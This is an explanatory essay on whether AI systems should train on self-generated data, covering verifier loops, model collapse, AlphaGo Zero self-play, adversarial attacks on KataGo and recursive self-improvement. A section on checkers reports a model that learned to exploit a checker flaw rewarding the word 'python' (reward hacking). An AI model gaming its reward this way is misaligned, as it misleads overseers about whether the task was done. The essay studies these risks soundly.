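# Should AI systems be allowed to train on data they generate themselves?

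## What it means for an AI system to train on its own output

In December 2025, Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, told the Guardian that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful (*Ultimate Risk: AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*). He thought this could set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves ever faster, or could be the moment when people lose control. He also thought governments and society at large should take part in what the interview called "the biggest decision".

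Some of what Kaplan described is already routine. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces in response to other text. Training changes the weights. Developers used to train models mainly on material from people, such as books, web pages, computer code and answers by paid experts. They now also train a model on material from the model itself, an earlier version of it or a copy. Such material is self-generated data, and training on it is self-training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the shift. Expert data are scarce and expensive, and once a model does a task about as well as its human teachers, it can learn little more from their corrections.

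### The loop

Mathematics gives the simplest case. A developer gives a model a large set of problems, and the model writes a solution to each. A program checks the final answers against an answer key and discards the solutions that got them wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the remaining solutions, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. This adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce similar solutions. The updated model then attempts the problems again, starting a second round. This recipe goes back to a method called STaR. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it as still the basis of self-training for reasoning.

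Reinforcement learning combines selection and training. Each output receives a score, and training makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The loop of generating, selecting and training is the same, but nobody has to assemble a data set in between.

Whether such a loop is harmless or alarming depends in large part on four choices. One is what other data to include. A developer can train the model on its own output alone or mix in fresh human material at every round. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) reviews experiments in which models deteriorated most where self-generated data gradually replaced the real data.

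Systems also differ in who or what selects the outputs used for training. The selector may be an answer key, a program's test suite, a human rater, a second model, or the same model, or there may be no selection at all. A model can be called self-improving even if it doesn't do the selecting itself. Yang and colleagues require only that a self-improving model's loop run without continuous human supervision, and they expressly allow outside verifiers and teacher models.

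Systems also differ in what a round changes, which is usually the model's weights. But an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, can also save notes, write itself reusable instructions or edit the code around it while its weights stay the same. A developer may instead use the output to train the next model. These changes last for different lengths of time. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can roll back a bad weight update, whereas a faulty instruction in a library that many agents share can spread.

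Lastly, a person or an automated process has to approve the next round. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the loop while people audit the results and decide on release. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey falls under the second. They add that outsiders can see only what the leading companies publish about their internal work, so the survey may well miss the most advanced loops.

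### Why output alone brings in nothing new

Suppose a model has learned the wrong population for a small town. A developer has it write ten thousand articles about the town and trains it on all of them. The articles may be fluent and varied, but they don't bring the model closer to the true figure. Their content comes only from the model's weights and from the random draws the software uses to pick words, and those draws contain no information about the town.

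Information theory has a general statement of this, the data-processing inequality: no processing of a signal can increase the information that the signal carries about its source. Li and colleagues apply it to self-training. Write X for the truth about the task, Z₀ for the model before a round, Z₁ for the model after it, and I(X; Z) for the mutual information between truth and model, that is, how much the model's state reduces one's uncertainty about X. If the training data depend on X only through Z₀, and Z₁ depends only on those data, then

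I(X; Z₁) ≤ I(X; Z₀).

At best, therefore, each new model matches the previous one. In practice, a finite sample of text leaves out rare things, and the next model learns from that sample. Over repeated rounds, the losses add up to what researchers call model collapse, a decline in variety and accuracy.

Adding a selection step does not help if the same model does the selecting. Li and colleagues trained a model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether responses met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own previous judgments. The responses stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them at each iteration until it rejected nearly all of them, even though its criticisms looked plausible at every step.

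The argument is sound, but it covers a narrower case than it may seem to, since it assumes that nothing else enters the loop. An answer key does enter. Call the outside signal S, and the bound becomes

I(X; Z₁) ≤ I(X; Z₀) + I(X; S | Z₀),

where the added term is whatever the signal reveals about the truth beyond what the model already holds. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. A developer can collect millions of verdicts, though, and this is how a model can learn from text it wrote itself: the text supplies the candidates and the outside check supplies the information.

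The checker's knowledge therefore limits what a model can learn from the loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. Filtering by an outside checker prevented collapse and brought early gains. Over many rounds, however, the model converged on the checker's central estimate, including any bias in it, so with an imperfect checker the gains level off and may reverse. The paper also tested an image generator that had seen only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered images, it drew clear digits, while the same generator trained without filtering degenerated badly.

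A second reply questions whether the inequality measures the right thing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain every fact about good play, so a program that learns chess from the rules alone gains no new information. Actual players and models have limited computing power, so carrying out a computation can make available to them information that was previously only implicit.

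Their experiment used cellular automata, rows of black or white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the row that results after 48 steps. Under one rule, the pattern was so simple that the models soon had nothing left to learn. Under another, the result looked random and the models made no progress. A third produced complicated but partly regular patterns, and the models kept improving throughout training. The three rules are about equally short and take about the same amount of computation to run. So computation can create something worth learning, but that depends heavily on which computation is run.

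Language models hold implicit knowledge, in that they often recognise a good answer more reliably than they produce one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls training that narrows this gap by using the model as its own verifier "sharpening". In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in several model families and found that one version of it grows with the computing power used in a model's initial training. A survey by Chen and colleagues describes *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), in which a model started from questions without answers, filtered its solutions by its own verification, and got better at mathematics, science and coding. The survey also reports an influential negative result, that without outside feedback language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

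The second reply seems right for chess and much of mathematics, where the truth follows from rules the system already has. It doesn't apply to the population of the town, which can't be derived from anything in the weights. For facts of that kind, the loop needs information from outside.

### What a checker lets through

An outside check can remove most of the wrong answers from a model's training data, but some may remain. If a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 300 right, and the developer trains on every answer, 70% of the training data are wrong. A checker that passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would keep 300 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so about 10% of the training data would be wrong.

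The 5% is an invented figure, and real checkers vary a good deal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report error rates for two kinds of checker on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A program that applied fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Carrying those rates over to the example gives the following (a rough exercise, as the rates would shift with the problems and with the model):

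| Checker | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of training data that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Invented: passes 5% of wrong answers | 300 | 35 | 10% |
| Fixed rules | 269 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model | 251 | 235 | 48% |

The difficulty of the problems matters as much as the checker. If the model gets only 30 of the 1,000 right, the checker with the 5% error rate also passes about 49 wrong answers, so about 62% of the training data are wrong. A checker that works well on an easy set is close to useless on a hard one, which is where developers most want the model to improve.

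The checker in the original example caught 665 errors and missed 35. Running it again would remove none of the 35 if it always gives the same verdict. Their effect on the next round depends on whether they share a pattern, which Gupta and Joshi conclude matters more than how many there are. In one study they review, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Scattered errors like these mostly slow learning down, although some models tolerate far fewer of them. In another experiment in the review, Egashira and colleagues introduced a patterned error by making the checker wrongly reward answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to trigger this flaw, and its rate of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. This is reward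 hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

Software offers a real parallel to the invented 5%. SWE-bench tests how well models repair reported faults in actual programs, and it counts a repair as a success if it passes the program's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of the repairs that passed were wrong. The estimate rests on a hand-checked sample containing 22 wrong repairs, half of which would have passed even if SWE-bench had run all of the developers' tests.

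### Self-training and recursive self-improvement

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, traces the "intelligence explosion" in Kaplan's interview to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would design even better ones. This process is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, each of which does the same.

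Not all companies use the term this way. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. The computer scientist John Thickstun remarks there that RSI has been under way for years by the looser definition, because people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

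Self-training is more ordinary than recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the mathematics loop, people wrote the recipe, picked the problems and supplied the answer key. After fifty rounds the model may be much better at mathematics, but the recipe hasn't changed. Two recent frameworks draw the boundary at whether the procedure itself changes. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) separates systems that improve by a fixed updating procedure from those that revise the procedure, and calls only the latter RSI. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) speaks of recursive development only where a system modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its later updates. RSI also doesn't require self-generated data. A model could write better training code, or design a better chip, for a successor that learns entirely from human text.

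The two overlap when a model's output makes its successor better at producing such output. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count this as a form of RSI in its own right. One generation uses a lot of computing power to produce proofs, tools and long chains of reasoning. Developers distil the results into the next generation, which starts from a higher level and can go further for the same effort. They suggest that this may already be happening with models that reason at length before they answer. They also name a likely limit: the loop could stall or degenerate if evaluation methods fail to keep up with what they have to evaluate.

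The mathematics loop can also become RSI gradually. A developer may let the model choose the problems, later let it write the checker, and eventually stop reviewing the rounds. No single step turns the loop into RSI, but each gives up human control over part of the procedure. Kaplan describes the choice as how much autonomy to give the systems, which fits this gradual change better than a question about data would. A ban on training on self-generated data would stop the mathematics loop, even though it has an answer key, but would still allow a system that rewrites its own training procedure and learns from human text.

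## Go programs that learned only from games against themselves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play (games against itself). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned from self-play alone, without human games. It is probably the clearest success so far of a system trained only on data it generated itself.

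### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network produces a list of probabilities, p, one for each possible move, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (that player will win). The network's weights start out random, so the first games are random too.

To choose a move, the program uses the network to guide a tree search of possible continuations. The search runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. At each step, it picks the move with the highest sum of an average forecast and a bonus. The average covers the positions already reached through that move. The bonus is larger for moves the network rates as likely and smaller for moves the search has already tried often. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the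 averages for each move along the line. After all the simulations, the share that began with each move gives a second list of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move.

Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually better than p. In the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, the network alone had a rating of 3,055 and the network with search had 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

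When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. It labels each position with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves a.

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gave v = 0.2 in a position from which the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. Suppose the search spent 90% of its simulations on one move and 10% on another, while the network gave each move 50%. The term is then 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.33 when the network also gives them 90% and 10%. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the total by a constant, c = 0.0001. This keeps the weights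 small and makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

So the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves, which become the next training targets.

To keep training on track, each new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it took over generating the training games. The program also added random noise to the network's move probabilities and varied its first 30 moves so that it wouldn't play the same few games over and over.

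After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method but had started from human games.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred some that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences, only late in its training, although beginners learn them in their first lessons.

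In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed most of what was specific to Go. Their program, AlphaZero, used one algorithm with nearly identical settings for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and trained a separate network for each. It allowed for draws, did not use the symmetry of the Go board, and updated each network continually instead of applying the 55% test. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong.

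### What the rules supply

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) notes that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, win or lose. A computer can therefore determine the winner of any finished game without error and with very little computation. This gave DeepMind a check independent of the players that it could apply to millions of games. Scoring a game between two superhuman programs also takes no more skill than scoring one between beginners, whereas a person or language model marking essays may become unable to judge them well as the writer improves.

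The search also uses the rules to work out exactly what position follows from each move. Since both players are the same program, they are always about equally strong, so neither side wins every game and the results stay informative.

"Without human knowledge" needs some qualification, because people supplied the rules, the grid-shaped input and the fact that a rotated Go board is equivalent to the original. They also had to define success, which was easy for Go. They chose a formal scoring system because the conventions human players use don't give a definite result if a game stops early.

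Self-play is still producing results, including in games where players can't see everything. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play an online strategy game with only wins and losses as feedback. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos, after 163 million games against itself, beat a four-time Stratego world champion 15–1, with 4 draws.

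However, the rules only establish who won a game, not whether the winner's position was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studied this difference in Connect Four, which is small enough for an exact solver to give the best moves in every position. An AlphaZero-style program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, and in 60 test games against itself it made at least one mistake in every game. The player to move went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost, because the opponent, which was the same program, failed to take advantage. The rules score such a game correctly, but training on it teaches the network to rate a lost position as won.

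Kong and colleagues found something similar in Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing blocks of squares from a rectangle. When they added the solver's best moves to the training signal, the program played all 60 games perfectly on a 10 × 11 board. But it found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. They suggest that perfect play may never reach many of those positions, so the program had little chance to learn them.

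### What self-play missed in Go

Nobody has an exact solver for full-sized Go, so researchers need other ways to find a strong program's mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. There was some reason to expect these opponents to fail, since idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

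The opponent program started from random weights and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply. It learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It was rewarded only for beating KataGo, not for playing good Go in general.

The first opponent won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second opponent, which exploited a deeper weakness. It let KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

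The second opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge KataGo to be well above the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Yet the opponent was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked among beginners.

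People could copy the strategy. According to Tseng (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the first to do so was Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a member of the team. Pelrine studied the opponent's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

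KataGo probably has this weakness because ring-shaped groups almost never come up in normal play, so its own games gave it little practice at judging them. Millions of correctly scored games could not reveal the weakness, because it shows only in games that self-play was unlikely to produce.

### Attempts at repair

If missing examples were the only problem, adding them should solve it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained new opponents against each repaired program.

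KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defense. From December 2022, a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, began with hand-made positions containing rings. The original opponent stopped winning, but new ones beat KataGo with rings of a different size and shape. One found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and then trained KataGo against it, repeating this for nine rounds. The final KataGo almost always beat nearly all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still did well against it, and a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

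The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The team therefore trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the new program had the same weakness.

| Program | Simulations per move | New opponent's win rate |
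|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practised on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The comparison is rough, since the opponents had different amounts of training, but the first two defences do seem to have helped. None of the defences brought the program up to the standard of an amateur, who can avoid the trap by capturing the small group inside the ring. Missing examples are only part of the explanation, because even with many rings in its training data, KataGo learned to handle those particular rings but not the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore unusual strategies. They suggest training against a varied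 population of opponents, or against far more attacks. Training against more attacks would currently take a lot of computing power, since finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as defending against them.

The weakness may well persist. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is weaker evidence than recorded games, but it fits the earlier findings.

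### What follows for permission

Developers seeking permission to use a self-trained system will usually cite its results. KataGo's were excellent, but they came from games against other versions of itself, which shared its weakness, and against people who were trying to play well. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited the weakness during about three years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. Finding it took an outside team with access to the network, a budget for computing power and the aim of making KataGo fail. Where failures would do serious harm, a self-trained system should be approved only after a search of that kind, repeated after every repair. Requiring human training data instead would not obviously help, since rings of stones are rare in people's games too.

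There is little reason to require any of this for a Go program. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without human intervention, and an automatic test decided which network produced the next games. That is a great deal of autonomy, but the program can only place a stone or pass, and the worst outcome is a lost game. The training procedure also stayed fixed, so the loop was not recursive self-improvement. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences. Profit is easy to calculate, so a trading program that learned in a simulated market could have an equally exact check. It could still lose real money the first time another trader did something that the simulation had never produced.

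## Language models trained repeatedly on their own text

A developer may train a language model on its own articles and stories without any outside check, whereas the rules of Go determine a winner whenever a program plays against itself. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested what happens after several rounds of training on generated text. The paper made "model collapse" a widely known term. It distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

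### The experiment in Nature

The team started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which together made a data set as large as the original. Each new model generated the training data for the one after it, up to generation 9, counting the model trained on real articles as generation 0. The team ran each version of the experiment five times.

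They measured the damage by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards.

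In one version of the experiment, the later models saw no original articles and trained for five passes through the data. Shumailov and colleagues give the resulting loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the 34 they report for the first model. *Position*, a critique of the research on collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), reports that in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper, perplexity first rose, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The later models were clearly worse, but they had still learned much of the task.

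In the other version, each round included a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. This suggests that a small amount of human text can prevent much of the decline. However, these models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the kept data may not explain the whole difference.

The paper is famous largely for its samples of text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 0 model wrote about architecture, though it already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team discouraged repetition, the models did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

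The team also had the first model score the text of its successors. Over the generations, the first model rated more and more passages as very likely, but a growing minority were passages it would almost never have written. So the later models became more predictable overall but also made new kinds of errors.

The models generated text using beam search, which probably made matters worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) explains that settings that reduce randomness remove rare cases from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

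### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one comes from finite samples, which tend to leave out rare things.

The second error comes from the limits of the model. If the data have two peaks and the model can represent only one, the fit will be wrong even with unlimited data. On its own, though, this error doesn't grow after the first generation, because a second one-peaked model can copy the first one perfectly.

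The third comes from imperfect training. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, so it can miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Greater flexibility can help, but it can also hurt by letting the model fit random noise in its training sample.

### Refitting a bell curve

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, as the simplest case shows. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n new numbers from that, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the one that makes the observed sample most probable, sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean:

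s² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ².

With n = 100 samples per round, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left. The mean also drifts, because each round's sample is slightly off-centre. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

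Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so that the expected variance no longer shrinks. This doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with the corrected estimate the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The average stays at 100% only because a few chains end up with very large variances. In a typical chain of 100 rounds with n = 100, about 36% remains. (Without the correction, a typical chain keeps only about 13%, well below the average of 37%.)

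Rare cases disappear first. In the original distribution, about 1 number in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37%, only about 1 in 1.4 million is that far away, if the mean has not changed. Meanwhile, the share of numbers within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%. A test made up of ordinary cases would therefore show little sign of the loss.

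When the data consist of separate items, such as phrases, a rare one can disappear in a single round of training. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1 of every 2,000 passages a model generates, and the next model trains on 1,000 passages. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the phrase. For a phrase that occurs in 1 of every 100 passages, the chance is about 4 in 100,000. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, a missing phrase has a probability of zero and can't return in later rounds.

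In this simple model, only one item eventually remains. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of rounds before this happens is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. They estimate that with as much text as the internet holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse; the loss of rare items is a more immediate danger.

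### Keeping the old data

The mathematics in the Nature paper assumes that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. (The original article misprinted the symbols for this assumption, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected them in *Author Correction*.) Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new.

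They compared the two policies in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each round supplies n examples, with random noise of variance σ² in the answers. If new data replace old, the expected error after t rounds, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

E(replace) = σ²d / (n − d − 1) × t.

They took this formula from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. If the data accumulate, the error is

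E(accumulate) = σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. This is because the data from round t make up only 1/t of the pile, so their noise shifts the fitted model by only 1/t as much and adds only 1/t² as much to the squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe a policy in between, in which the developer discards all the old data but generates a larger set each time, as large as the accumulated pile would have been. The terms of the sum are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total grows slowly but without limit. With d = 10, n = 100 and σ² = 1, the errors are:

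| Policy | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.11 | 1.12 | 11.2 |
| Replace with ever larger sets | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Accumulate | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Generating more text slows the decline, but keeping the original data stops it. A developer who discards old data can also stop it by increasing the sample size fast enough, though this soon becomes expensive. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which a slightly biased estimate stays near the true value if the sample size grows faster than the square of the number of rounds, but moves away from it at some slower rates.

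The experiments with language models agreed with the formulas. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the last, the error on the original kind of story rose. When they accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so these experiments began with machine-written text. They show that an original data set can anchor later models, whoever wrote it.)

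The result was less reassuring for image generators trained on photographs of faces. Their error kept rising even with accumulating data, though much more slowly. The later faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Less common features can therefore disappear even when the average error stays bounded.

### Harm from a small synthetic share

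Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Let p be the synthetic share and c² the average squared difference between the answers in the synthetic data and those in the real data, leaving noise aside. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

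E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

Adding data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so beyond some point a larger training set no longer helps, even if only 1% of it is synthetic. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem either, because with enough data the best weight for them is close to zero.

The formula also shows that the harm can be small. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. A synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error, and the ordinary error falls to that level only with a million examples. A share of 50% adds 0.25, which exceeds the ordinary error with more than 400 examples. The claim about 1% is therefore correct in the limit of very large data sets, but the loss it describes may be tiny.

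The result also depends on c² staying fixed as the data grow, so that the synthetic data contain the same mistakes however much the developer collects. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the generator's mistakes came from noise in a finite sample and shrank as the sample grew. Both sets of results can be correct, since the two groups also define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it even if performance only stops improving with more data.

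Dohmatob and colleagues also tested small GPT-2 language models on machine-written children's stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as training data increased. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau eventually, but this experiment showed only the slowdown.

Their definition of synthetic data matters for policy because it covers any training data that differ in distribution from the data the developer tests the model on. Human text full of errors would count as synthetic, while machine-written text that matched the real data perfectly would do no harm. The theorem therefore concerns data quality and gives no reason to treat all machine-written text alike.

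### How developers actually train

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions concern the average error, others concern the shape of the distribution, such as lost variety, missing rare cases or invented content, and one concerns how much more data helps. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had not happened.

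To decide which results matter in practice, Schaeffer and colleagues described how leading companies pretrain models, meaning the initial training on huge amounts of text. Computing power, data quality and data quantity were all rising. Meta, for example, trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. Synthetic text was accumulating alongside real text, whose share was falling. By this standard, the least realistic assumption in the dispute is that synthetic text fully replaces real text, because developers still have the real text when they train the next model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average performance will not break down, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much or how quickly.

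This reading seems fair, with some reservations. Schaeffer is also the second author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers are not independent. The description of industry practice dates from early 2025 and covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers fine-tune models on much smaller datasets, where one round of self-generated data could easily outweigh the human examples.

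Accumulation is also an idealisation. In the formula, each model trains on all the data accumulated so far, so the hundredth needs a hundred times as much as the first. A developer with a limited budget would train on a sample instead. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to level off in that case, but they knew of no proof. Synthetic text also may not arrive in equal batches. The same researchers cite a 2024 estimate that ChatGPT alone was producing about a thousandth as many words a day as all of humanity. If the output of such systems grows fast enough, some of the guarantees no longer apply. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can remain accurate even as the real share of accumulating data shrinks towards zero. The paper also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily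 quickly.

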